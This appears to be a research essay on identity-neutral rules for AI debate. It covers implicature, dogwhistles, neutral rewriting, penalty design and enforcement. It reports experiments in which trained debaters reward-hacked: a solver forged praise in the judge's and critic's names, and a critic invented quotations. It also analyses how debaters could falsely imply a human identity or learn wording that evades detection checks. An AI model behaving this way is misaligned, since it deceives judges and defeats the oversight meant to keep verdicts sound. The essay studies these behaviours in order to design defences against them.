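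Impersonal text could also make judges less sympathetic to the people a decision affects. Prosecutors in the 2019–20 pilot recommended charges in 68% of cases after reading the masked reports, but charged only 57% after seeing the full files. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest the missing personal details may have made prosecutors harsher, though the prosecutors may also have expected the full files to contain more evidence of guilt. In the housing-benefit debate, a judge who reads only about "claimants" and "processing times" may give too little weight to how a delay affects a family.

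Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more sceptical. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not lower trust. Nearly half of the people who were given a button to check the answer clicked it, and trust fell only among them. A debate organiser could therefore attach a source to each factual claim in the rewritten speeches and require the judge to open the sources for the claims the debaters dispute.

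## How could a debater signal identity within the rules?

A debater can lead a judge to picture it as a tenant, a parent or a Democrat without making any identity claims. The people it quotes, the words it chooses, its remarks about the other side or the values it appeals to may create this impression. The narrow and middle versions of an identity-neutral rule allow most such signals because they ban only claims. The broad version covers more of them, but it requires someone to decide what a speech implies, and philosophers of language have explained why that is difficult.

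### Five kinds of signal

In the housing-benefit debate, the side in favour of the AI system could send each of these signals without stating who it is.

| Signal | Mild example | Narrow and middle versions | Broad version | Would neutral rewriting remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A witness who resembles the judge | Quoting a retired bus driver to a judge who is one | Allow | Allows | No, if quotations stay intact |
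| A presupposition or inclusive pronoun | "Our council should answer letters on time." | Unclear | Forbids | Yes |
| One camp's vocabulary and examples | Saying "welfare", and citing a case from a taxpayers' group | Allow | Forbids, if they suggest a side | The word, but not the example |
| A description of opponents | "Even Republican councillors admit the delays are too long." | Allow | Forbids, if it suggests a side | Mostly |
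| A choice of values | "The state should pay what it owes on time." | Allow | Forbids, if read literally | No |

The bus driver's testimony may be genuine and relevant, but the debater signals identity by choosing it. A debater that knows about the judge can search the inquiry's record for a witness similar to the judge and seem to speak for people like the judge. A rewriter could leave out the witness's old job if it has nothing to do with the delay.

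A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without stating it. A debater who says "Our council should answer letters on time" makes a claim about the council and, by saying "our", presupposes that they live in the city. Changing "our" to "the" removes the signal without changing the claim.

A debater who writes that "even Republican councillors" complained about delays implies that Republicans are the least likely to complain. A Democrat is more likely to put it that way, so the judge may guess the debater's side. Without "even", the sentence still reports a useful fact, and a judge who knows the council's politics can work out why it matters that Republicans complained.

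Appeals to values are the hardest case. Paying debts on time may sound conservative, and keeping families in their homes may sound progressive, but both are reasons for faster decisions. A designer who adopts the broad version of the rule should therefore exempt these appeals.

### Implying without saying

The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has said nothing false or even critical, but has implied something unflattering, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal. Grice called this an implicature.

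Listeners can work out an implicature because they assume that speakers are cooperating. They expect a remark to be true, relevant, clear and about as informative as the conversation requires. If it seems to fall short, they look for something the speaker might believe that would explain it. For example, a debater might say, "Anyone who has queued at the housing office with a toddler knows what delay does." The argument doesn't depend on the toddler, so a judge who assumes that the debater had a reason to mention one may conclude that the debater is remembering its own child.

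Fact-checking won't expose a false identity that a debater only implies. As Grice pointed out, what a speaker says can be true when what the speaker implies is false. For example, an AI debater might say that people who have queued with toddlers know what delay does. That is probably true, but it falsely implies that the debater is one of those people.

Rewording may not help either. An implicature usually depends on what the speaker said and the context, so a paraphrase will normally carry it too. "Parents who have waited at the housing office with small children understand the effects of delay" is more formal, but it still suggests that the speaker is a parent. The exception is an implicature that depends on the manner of speaking, such as one created by a strangely long-winded description of a simple act. A neutral rewriter can remove that kind by changing the style, but it would have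 to change the content to remove the suggestion of parenthood.

An implicature can also be indefinite, because several explanations may fit the same remark. The debater might be a parent, might have worked at the housing office, or might just want a vivid image. An enforcer who has to name the signalled identity may be unable to settle on one.

However, speakers can cancel such implicatures. The debater could add "though I have never queued there myself". Context can also cancel them. If an organiser announces that both debaters are AI systems, the judge has good reason to reject the idea that either has a child.

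The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* discusses a different group of implications, which come from the meaning of the words rather than from the conversation. For example, "as a Spaniard" implies that someone is Spanish without strictly saying so. By the same reasoning, "As a single mother, I want faster decisions" strictly says only that the speaker wants faster decisions. A pedantic debater could therefore argue that this kind of phrase, the most obvious breach of the middle version, doesn't explicitly state an identity.

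A designer can prevent this dispute by defining an explicit claim as anything about the speaker that the words, in their ordinary meaning, state or presuppose. The definition covers "as a single mother", "my landlord" and "our council", which settles the unclear entry in the table. It excludes the remark about the toddler, because the judge has to reason about why the debater made it.

### Deniability

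A debater accused of hinting can say that it meant only what it literally said. Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* examines why such denials often succeed even when everyone involved understood the hint. Her oldest example is Henry II of England, who reputedly asked in 1170, "Will no one rid me of this meddlesome priest?" His knights killed the Archbishop of Canterbury, and Henry denied having wanted a murder.

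According to Camp, listeners rely on unstated assumptions about the speaker and the situation to recognize an insinuation. Those assumptions can be obvious to everyone present and still be very hard to prove. A speaker who denies the insinuation acts as if different assumptions had applied, under which an innocent reading would have been natural. Speakers can also hint through pauses, gestures and tone of voice, which a written record won't show. AI debates are normally in writing, so debaters have fewer ways to insinuate than people in a room do.

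An opponent has no very good reply. Replying "That isn't true" disputes the literal claim, which may well be true. Asking "Are you pretending to be a parent?" gets closer to the problem, but it introduces the idea to any judge who had missed it. The debater can also answer that its opponent brought up the subject. Objecting also uses up words the opponent needed for its own case.

Elizabeth Fricker argues that nobody can ever hold a speaker to an insinuation, because the accusation depends on private intentions that nobody else can check. Camp disagrees. On her account, a denial is plausible only if the remark has another reasonable interpretation that would make it a sensible contribution to the conversation. If every reasonable interpretation includes the risky message, the speaker is responsible for it, whatever they claim to have meant. She argues that criminal liability for indirect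 speech works in a similar way.

Camp's standard suits AI debaters because nobody has to work out what a model intended. It would allow "A single parent has no second income to cover the rent", which is an ordinary point about money. But it would probably also allow the remark about the toddler, because a reasonable reader could take it as a figure of speech. The broad version forbids that remark, so Camp's standard is more lenient.

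Camp's standard is for deciding whether a speaker deserves blame, while the broad version is meant to protect the judge from an influence. An organiser can therefore delete a remark that seems likely to mislead without finding that the debater did anything wrong.

### Signals that only some people notice

An enforcer can also miss a signal completely. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, studies political messages that only part of an audience picks up. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political rhetoric, but many fundamentalist Christians knew the phrase as a reference to the power of Christ. They could also conclude that Bush was one of them, so the phrase could signal his identity in the same way that a debater's wording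 could signal the debater's.

Saul calls this an overt dogwhistle because its intended audience recognises it. *An account of overt intentional dogwhistling* (2022) divides the hidden message into two parts: a perspective that the speaker expresses and a signal of where the speaker stands. An enforcer outside the intended audience may see nothing unusual. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) points out that the form of the words alone doesn't determine what a dogwhistle means. To find out what a speech suggests, an organiser should therefore ask readers from several political and social backgrounds.

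A covert dogwhistle works on people who don't notice it. Saul describes a 2005 experiment in which people chose between spending on prisons and spending on antipoverty programmes. One version of the question said the prisons were for "violent criminals", and the other said "violent inner city criminals". Participants' racial attitudes predicted their answers only when the question included "inner city". With that wording, racial conservatives became more likely to favour prisons, and racial liberals more likely to oppose them.

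If a phrase moves half the judges 5 points toward a debater and the other half 5 points away, the average effect is zero, even though the phrase has changed many verdicts. Researchers who test identity signals should therefore record judges' political views beforehand and report the effect separately for each political group.

Covert dogwhistles also show a limit of any rule about the speaker's identity. The phrase "inner city" makes people's attitudes toward a group influence how they judge a question, but it doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the speaker. When it doesn't, even the broad version of the rule wouldn't cover it.

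Neutral presentation may not be enough to prevent such effects. Saul reports a 2002 study that showed people a political advertisement criticising wasteful government spending, with different pictures in each version. Racial resentment had little influence on which candidate people preferred if they saw an unrelated, non-political advertisement instead. It had more influence after the political one, even when the pictures were neutral images such as medical files and the Statue of Liberty. This influence disappeared when the advertisement showed black people in ways that contradicted racist stereotypes.

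Housing benefit is also government spending, so an impersonal speech about it might activate similar attitudes in some judges. Adding accurate information about who claims the benefit could help more than removing colourful language. But the evidence concerns American television advertising from more than twenty years ago, and nobody seems to have tried this in AI debate.

Drawing attention to a covert dogwhistle can weaken it. Saul's main example is a 1988 campaign advertisement about Willie Horton, a black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on temporary release. The more people saw of it, the more closely their racial resentment predicted support for George H. W. Bush. This link began to weaken once Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. An opponent in an AI debate may therefore benefit from pointing out a signal that judges haven't consciously noticed, but pointing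 out an insinuation they have already understood may only repeat it. *A Simple Theory of Overt and Covert Dogwhistles* (2023) accepts Saul's distinction between overt and covert dogwhistles but rejects her explanation of it, so the reason for the difference is still disputed.

### Deliberate signals and winning habits

A debater might say "our council" because it has learned that the judge lives in the city and expects the phrase to help. It might also say it out of habit. If speeches with "our council" win slightly more often than speeches with "the council", training will favour the first phrase. This can happen without the debater planning to pass for a resident or its developers noticing the phrase.

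On Saul's account, people can pass on a dogwhistle without recognising it, as reporters did when they replayed the Horton advertisement in news stories. Some dogwhistles may not even have been created deliberately. She mentions a suggestion that "crafty", in sports commentary, signals that a player is white, although no commentator set out to make it do so. Saul thinks that people who unknowingly repeat a dogwhistle are still the speakers and need to pay attention to its effects, but aren't carrying out the manipulation themselves.

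An organiser can get some evidence of whether a signal is deliberate by changing what the debater is told about the judge. If it says "our council" only when told that the judge is local, it is adapting to the judge, whereas saying it to everyone is more likely a general habit. Comparing speeches from before and after training would show whether the phrase became more common, and randomly assigning the wording would show whether it helps win debates. These tests can't prove intent, though, because a model can also learn to adapt to judges as a habit.

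The difference matters little for protecting a verdict, because the judge reads the same words either way, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. Withholding information about the judge should reduce adaptation, but it won't remove a habit that works on most judges. A detector isn't a complete solution either, because training against one can teach a model to avoid detection instead of to stop signaling.

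### How well do language models recognise coded politics?

Language models can often guess a writer's party from a single argument, though not very reliably. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, GPT-4o guessed the party behind each of 22,265 arguments by Debate.org users who had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats. It scored 0.647 on a measure combining precision and recall, where random guessing would score 0.5. Its score was about as low as random guessing when its reported confidence was lowest, and above 0.8 when its confidence was highest. An identity check could use such ratings to send only the clearest cases to a human reviewer.

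The score depended heavily on the subject. Combining GPT-4o's most confident guesses about each user raised it to 0.750 for political arguments and 0.742 for religious ones. It was 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health, and lower for sport, music, fashion and films. Speeches on public policy will probably reveal more than speeches on non-political factual topics. Judges will also learn more about a debater if they can follow it from one debate to the next, so an organiser should give debaters new labels each time.

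These scores don't measure how well a model detects style. Most Debate.org users presumably argued for positions they believed in, and a model could guess that someone who opposed abortion was a Republican without detecting any coded language. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

Newer models have been tested on coded language, though not on party politics. *Beyond Surface Forms* used 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, where people often disguise sensitive meanings to avoid moderation. Models were more accurate with its guide to these disguises than with the best existing guide, by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Sonnet 4.6. A better guide therefore still helps, but only modestly once a model has a good one. *IYKYK* (2025), which studies the private vocabulary of extremist groups, cites an earlier finding that models explain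 dogwhistles better when the prompt defines the term.

Finding new coded phrases is much harder than recognising known ones. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) gave software a fifth of the known dogwhistles in a collection of posts from Reddit, Gab or Twitter and asked it to find the rest. Three existing methods scored below 5% on every collection, using a measure that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. A new method scored 2 to 20 points higher. It looked for posts similar to those containing known dogwhistles, then examined them with language models or simpler classifiers.

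Sasse and colleagues used fairly small open models, so their results understate what the best systems can do. The task also differs from checking a debate, because many of the dogwhistles were hateful and the software had to search up to 7 million posts. Still, a list of known phrases is poor protection against signals that arise in training, because new phrases won't be on the list yet.

### What rewriting has to leave behind

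Even a perfect detector and a perfect rewriter would leave some information about identity. The reason becomes clear if a speech is divided into content, meaning the side it takes and the reasons it gives, and style, meaning everything else. Suppose a rewriter sees only the content, C, and produces a new speech, R. Once a reader knows C, reading R can't reveal anything more about the original speaker's identity, I:

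P(I | C, R) = P(I | C)

The rewrite therefore can't reveal more about the debater's identity than the content does. If the rewriter also preserves all the content, the reader can recover it from the rewrite, so the rewrite reveals exactly as much as the content and removes only what the style added.

Suppose 80% of a policy's supporters are Democrats, and speakers choose which side to argue. A reader who knows only that a speaker supports the policy can guess "Democrat" and be right 80% of the time. If the speaker's original wording raised the reader's accuracy to 90%, a perfect rewriter would bring it back down to 80%. Lowering it to 50% would require hiding which side the speaker was on, which a judge needs to know to decide the debate.

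How much an argument still reveals about identity under the rules depends on the subject. In California's race-blind charging reviews, the basic facts of a case gave almost no clue to whether the suspect was white, so careful masking could in principle hide race almost completely. On a motion that divides the political parties, the side a debater takes reveals a great deal about party affiliation. The debater's reasons can reveal more, because members of different parties may support the same policy for different reasons.

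Real rewriters leave traces of the original style and lose some of the content. If leakage falls below the level that the content alone would produce, the rewriter has probably damaged the arguments.

### Announcing a coin toss

An organiser can change what a debater's side reveals about their identity, without changing the speeches, by assigning sides with a coin toss and telling the judge beforehand. Suppose that in a group of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, 40 of the Democrats and 10 of the Republicans support the policy.

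| Who speaks for the policy | Democrats | Republicans | Share who are Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who supports it | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Everyone whom a fair coin assigns to it (on average) | 25 | 25 | 50% |

When speakers choose their own sides, supporting a policy favored by Democrats is evidence of being a Democrat. When a coin toss assigns the sides, Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to have to support the policy, so a speaker's side isn't evidence of their party. In Grice's terms, announcing the coin toss cancels the usual implication that people argue for what they believe.

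AI debaters don't belong to parties, but a judge used to human speakers may still infer their political lean from the side they argue. If two different models are debating, the organiser should toss a coin to decide which one argues each side. If the debaters are copies of one model, they share whatever political lean it has, so the judge can't use their sides to tell them apart politically.

The announcement doesn't cover the reasons a debater chooses. Suppose 70% of Democrats speaking for the policy would stress the danger of losing a home, compared with 30% of Republicans. Without a coin toss to assign sides, about 90% of the speakers who stressed it would be Democrats (28 of 31). With a coin toss, the share would still be 70%. The judge could no longer infer a debater's party from the side they argued, but their reasons would still be evidence of it, and neutral rewriting would preserve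 those reasons.

Even when judges know that a toss decided the sides, they may also draw some conclusions about a debater from the side it argues. An organiser could test this by telling a random half of the judges about the toss and, after the verdict, asking all of them what kind of person each debater sounded like. If both groups gave similar answers, the announcement would have had little effect.

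The toss doesn't change who supports the policy in the wider population. Eighty per cent of its supporters are still Democrats, and a Republican judge who knows this may resist the policy because of them, without believing anything about the debater. An identity-neutral rule can't prevent that. The organiser can at least recruit judges from both parties and compare their verdicts. If nearly all the Democrats vote for the policy and nearly all the Republicans vote against it, whichever debater argues better, the speeches have little influence on the result.

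## What makes debaters comply, and what should follow a breach?

An organiser who adopts an identity-neutral rule will probably start by writing it into the debaters' instructions. That may be enough if the models receive no further training. But when training rewards debaters for winning, the reward works against the instruction, and in the best available experiment it had the stronger effect on their behaviour.

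### Instructions against rewards

In the mathematics experiment from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had one model play both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which commented on it. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

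The critic's usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. But a critic that confirmed a correct solution could expect almost no reward, while one that raised a quibble and changed a single vote earned an eighth of the maximum. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it would object to the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. Critics explicitly prompted to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

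Training also overrode instructions to deceive. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. These solvers started out much less accurate than the others but reached a similar peak accuracy, apparently because solving the problem won votes more easily than disguising an error. What the judge rewarded mattered more than whether the prompt asked for honesty or deceit.

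An instruction not to claim an identity would come under the same pressure if identity claims won debates. But debaters might follow it for longer, because the gain from an identity claim is probably small and training can only reinforce what a debater sometimes does. The critic had plenty of practice at attacking, because many solutions really were wrong, whereas a debater told never to pose as a single mother may hardly ever try it. The instruction is therefore worth giving, but the organiser should keep measuring how often debaters break it.

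In the same experiment, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its own solution when no critic was present. It did this in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one example, the real judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about a secretary typing letters after the solver added comments in the critic's name that found no flaws and comments in the judge's name that praised the logic.

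The solver wrote lines for the other participants rather than claiming a social identity, such as being a woman, a mathematician or a Democrat. None of the three bans clearly covers this, so a designer should forbid it separately. Software could catch the crudest cases by searching a speech for the other participants' names.

When a critic took part, the solver did not develop the same hacking, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued.

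An opponent may do less to discourage an invented life story than a forged endorsement from the critic. The real critic can expose the endorsement by disagreeing, but nothing in the debate contradicts a debater who falsely claims to have waited nine months for housing benefit. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable, and they warn that AI judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions of value.

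They also found that when they trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A debater that wins debates about housing benefit with a life story could therefore soon use one in debates about road pricing.

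### The word limit as a precedent

Training did enforce another rule in the experiment, a length limit. In early trials without one, the critic's speeches grew until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. They stated the limit in the prompt and added a penalty proportional to the number of excess words. This stopped the critic from dominating. At 150 words, the critic grew more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally gained an advantage, but the solver's accuracy held steady.

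An identity-neutral rule also takes a device away from the debater instead of relying on the judge to ignore it. The judge in this experiment was already told to ignore persuasive language, but the solver could still win with authoritative language when there was no critic.

Word limits and bans on identity claims differ most in how easily an organiser can measure a breach. Software can count words without error, but an identity check misses some breaches and flags some permitted speeches. Breaches of a word limit also vary in degree, so a critic that writes 130 words under a 100-word limit can lose a little reward, and lose less with each cut towards the limit. An identity claim is hard to reduce gradually, because one phrase such as "as a single mother" may have its full effect at once. The organiser could scale the penalty to the check's estimated probability of a breach, but training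 would then reward any wording that lowered the estimate, including wording that only disguised the claim.

Both rules can reduce clarity. The word limit sometimes kept the critic from explaining a subtle error properly, even when a longer explanation could have helped the judge. An identity-neutral rule still allows every argument about housing benefit, but the permitted version can take longer. The single mother's sentence has 17 words, while the impersonal argument that replaced it has 40, which would be two-fifths of a 100-word speech. An organiser who uses both rules should therefore set a higher word limit.

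The experiment also had a harsher penalty, which replaced a player's whole reward with −1 if the player failed to put its private reasoning in the required format. Even a winner that did this ended up worse off than a loser. Such a penalty is reasonable when a program can check the format exactly, but it would be much harder to defend for a rule whose enforcement involves guesswork.

### How large should the penalty be?

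Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and a debater that follows the rule wins with probability w. An identity claim raises that probability by g. The check flags a speech that breaks the rule with probability p and a permitted speech with probability f, and each flag costs the debater a penalty S. The average rewards are then:

- with an identity claim: w + g − pS
- without one: w − fS

Breaking the rule pays when the first is larger, which simplifies to

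g > (p − f)S

To deter breaches, the penalty must therefore exceed g / (p − f). False positives weaken the deterrent because a debater that complies risks the penalty too. If the check flagged permitted speeches as often as breaches, no penalty would deter breaches.

Suppose a debater who makes an identity claim wins 5 more debates in 100 (g = 0.05), and the check catches 60% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of permitted speeches. To deter the claim, the penalty must exceed 0.05 / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 9% of the reward for winning. If the check catches only 10% of breaches, the penalty must exceed 0.05 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 1, the whole reward.

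The next table lists other values, with false positives kept at 5%, and the smallest penalty that would deter a breach in each case. Nobody has measured these quantities in AI debates, so the figures only illustrate how the penalty depends on them.

| Extra chance of winning | Check catches 90% | Check catches 60% | Check catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 5 points | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
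| 8 points | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.60 |

A modest penalty is enough to deter explicit claims across the plausible range of gains, because software detects them fairly well. Software often misses hints, so deterring them may require a very large penalty. A penalty of 1 equals the value of a win, and one permitted speech in 20 would receive it by mistake. If many of those speeches were flagged for quoting real claimants, training would teach debaters to stop quoting them.

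A penalty can also lead debaters to replace explicit claims with hints. Suppose S is 0.15. An explicit claim that adds 5 points loses 0.0325 on average, so training discourages it. A hint that adds 3 points but goes unnoticed 90% of the time still gains 0.0225. The debater stops saying "as a single mother" and starts talking about queuing with a toddler. That may still be an improvement, because the hint is less effective in this example, but the fall in explicit claims doesn't show the organiser that debaters are fully complying.

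Debaters may also learn wording that the check misses, which lowers p and makes the original penalty too small. The organiser can watch for this by running a second check whose results never affect the reward. If the first check finds fewer breaches each week and the second doesn't, the debaters are probably learning to evade the first.

The condition predicts which behaviour will earn more reward on average, and training tends to strengthen that behaviour even if the debater never calculates the odds.

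### Can a judge disregard what it has read?

Sometimes the judge will read a speech before anyone notices the breach. The organiser could then strike the offending claim and tell the judge to disregard it, as courts do with inadmissible evidence. Psychologists have often tested such instructions on mock jurors, usually students or volunteers who read or watch an invented trial.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains the ruling.

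The legal scholar David Sklansky is more optimistic. His *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) lists 33 studies in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. He concludes that instructions probably work, though imperfectly, and that other scholars have exaggerated their failures. For example, in a 1973 study at the London School of Economics, an instruction completely removed the effect of hearing about a defendant's earlier conviction, but later papers described the result as mixed or as showing no effect. The two reviews differ more in emphasis than in substance, since an instruction can remove much of an effect without removing all of it.

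*Beyond Instructions to Disregard* (Wilson, Spellman and York, 2014) suggests how much might remain. In the study, 225 students saw a mock murder trial in which the defendant blurted out that he had tried to warn the victim, and then gave individual verdicts.

| What happened to the remark | Share voting guilty |
|---|---|
| Students never heard it | 16% |
| Lawyer objected, and the judge told jurors to disregard it | 22% |
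| Nobody objected | 42% |
| Lawyer objected, and the judge allowed it | 51% |

The remark added 26 points when nobody objected and 6 when the judge struck it, so striking it removed about three-quarters of the effect. With only about 45 students in each group, the remaining 6 points could be chance. But students who heard the struck remark were more certain of guilt than those who never heard it, by a statistically significant 0.9 points on a nine-point scale.

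The reason given for the instruction seems to matter. In one of the studies on Sklansky's list, jurors ignored a wiretap more consistently when the judge called it unreliable than when the judge said the police had obtained it illegally. An organiser can give judges the more effective kind of reason, which is that the debater is an AI system and never waited for housing benefit. In another study on the list, an instruction seemed to work completely for jurors who discussed the case together but only partly for those who didn't, so it may work only partly for debate judges, who usually decide alone.

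A recent attempt to improve the instruction offers only limited evidence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) tested a package of four additions on mock jurors. The jurors promised beforehand to ignore inadmissible evidence and gave advice to future jurors. They later read the judge's reason for excluding the evidence and a defence lawyer's speech questioning why the prosecution had raised it. Of those who received the package, 37.2% voted to convict, compared with 46.5% of those who received only the usual instruction, a difference that was significant only in a one-sided test.

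The larger problem is that the inadmissible evidence had no measurable effect for the package to remove. The conviction rate was 43.5% among jurors who never heard the evidence and 44.7% among those who heard it without objection. The package pushed the rate below both figures, so it may have made jurors more suspicious of the prosecution. A debate organiser who strongly condemned a breach could likewise turn the judge against a debater whose other arguments were sound.

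General warnings have a similar drawback. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* tested the detailed instruction New Jersey gives jurors on the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence. The instruction made jurors rely less on weak identifications but did not make them better at telling weak ones from strong ones. A debate judge warned about personal stories might likewise start to doubt verified testimony. Some judges won't take in the warning at all. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a quarter of mock jurors did not remember an instruction about misinformation when asked about it directly, and the instruction had no effect on the jurors' decisions.

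Courts rely on instructions to disregard a claim largely because a new trial is expensive, but a new verdict in an AI debate can cost very little. The organiser can delete the claim and give the edited transcript to a new judge who never saw the original. The new judge can be a fresh copy of the model if the first judge was an AI, or another person if the first judge was human. Telling a judge to disregard a claim makes sense only when no replacement is available.

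### Should the opponent object?

The opponent has good reason to report a breach and may catch a hint that software has missed. But objecting in front of the judge repeats the claim and suggests that it matters. In the mock murder trial, the guilty rate was 51% when the judge overruled an objection and 42% when nobody objected. Wilson and colleagues found a similar gap in a second experiment with 309 students (63% against 55%). Neither difference was statistically significant. Reed, in *Calls for Speculation*, ran two further experiments and concluded that lawyers have less to fear from objecting than legal scholars suggest. It is therefore plausible but unproven that objecting backfires by drawing attention to the claim.

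An objection also has to make the judge discount the claim. A detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence on whether being aware of a bias helps judges resist it. In that experiment, rhetorical devices other than identity claims moved verdicts by 8.6 points. Some judges who read a debate containing a device explained their verdicts in writing. Of the 13 who alluded to a bias, 8 (62%) sided with the debater who had used the device, compared with 104 of the 162 (64%) who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning, and 9 of the 19 (47%) who pointed out a flaw in the reasoning.

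These numbers are far too small to show that noticing a bias is useless. With 13 judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 82%. Also, not all the judges were describing the device the researchers had added. One wrote that they were reserved and identified with the manner of a porter in the story, admitted "So I'm being biased" and still chose the wrong side. In the larger comparison among the same judges, those who could name the side with the device followed it less often, which suggests that specific awareness helps.

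A judge's vague sense that a debate was biased is less useful. When Liu and colleagues asked judges whether they had noticed biased debating, 55% said yes after a debate with a device, but so did 49% after one without. Judges who suspect bias that often when no device was used may easily believe a false accusation.

If debaters could win by accusing their opponents of making identity claims, some would presumably learn to make false accusations. Kenton and colleagues saw a critic learn to bluff after they weakened their mathematics judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solver or falsely said that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

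Letting the accused debater reply reduced the harm. The weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge. But the tone got worse, because the solver used capital letters and made accusations of its own.

It would be better for the opponent to object privately to the organiser before the judge reads the speech. The objection should quote the exact words so that software can confirm they appear in the speech. The identity check or a person then decides whether those words break the rule, and the judge never sees the dispute.

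Private objections would also make the check's flags more reliable, because the speeches that opponents report should break the rule more often than average. Only 27% of the flags were correct when 2% of speeches broke the rule, but about 95% would be correct if half the speeches it examined did.

The organiser can discourage speculative objections by penalising rejected ones. If an upheld objection adds 0.05 to the opponent's reward and a rejected one subtracts 0.15, the opponent can expect to gain from objecting only if it is more than 75% sure of success. The reward should depend on whether the objection is correct, not on whether it persuades the debate judge. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for being right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

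### Choosing a response

| Response | Does the judge see the claim? | Main harm if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the speech until the debater removes the claim | No | The debater has to reword a permitted argument |
| Strike the claim afterwards | Yes, unless a new judge takes over | The judge may ignore good evidence |
| Reduce the debater's reward | Yes, unless the organiser also blocks it | Training discourages a permitted argument |
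| Let the opponent object in the debate | Yes, usually twice | An innocent debater looks dishonest |

Blocking protects the verdict best, but it doesn't deter much on its own. A debater that can remove a blocked claim and resubmit loses nothing by trying, and the claims that the check misses still win votes. Adding a penalty solves this, and the penalty can be smaller than it would be without blocking, because a blocked claim gains the debater nothing. If the check catches 60% of breaches, blocking lowers the average gain of a 5-point claim from 0.05 to 0.02, and the necessary penalty from 0.09 to about 0.04. If the organiser instead strikes the claim after the judge has read it, and about a quarter of its effect remains, as in the mock murder trial, the penalty has to be about 0.05.

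A sensible policy for training would be to block explicit claims and deduct about 0.1 for each. Under these assumptions, that is enough to deter even an 8-point claim, and a compliant debater would lose only 0.005 per speech on average. The organiser can also remove suspected hints but shouldn't penalise them, because the penalty would have to be very large and would often be applied to speeches that contain no hint. Telling debaters nothing about the judge is a safer way to discourage hints.

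The penalty should affect the debater's reward, not the verdict. If a breach automatically lost the debate, a city might reject a good system for deciding housing benefit because the debater defending it had claimed to be a mother. The judge should decide the question from the edited transcript, and the organiser should deduct the penalty afterwards.

Reward penalties have no effect on a deployed debater that is no longer learning. If it breaks the rule, the organiser can block the speech, allow one more attempt, and replace the debater with another model arguing the same side if that attempt also fails. Repeated breaches are a reason to return the model to training. During training, the organiser can also act on the overall breach rate, which a check can estimate even when many of its individual flags are wrong. If the rate rises from 2% to 6% between two versions of a debater, the organiser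 can go back to the earlier version and find out what the judge has been rewarding.
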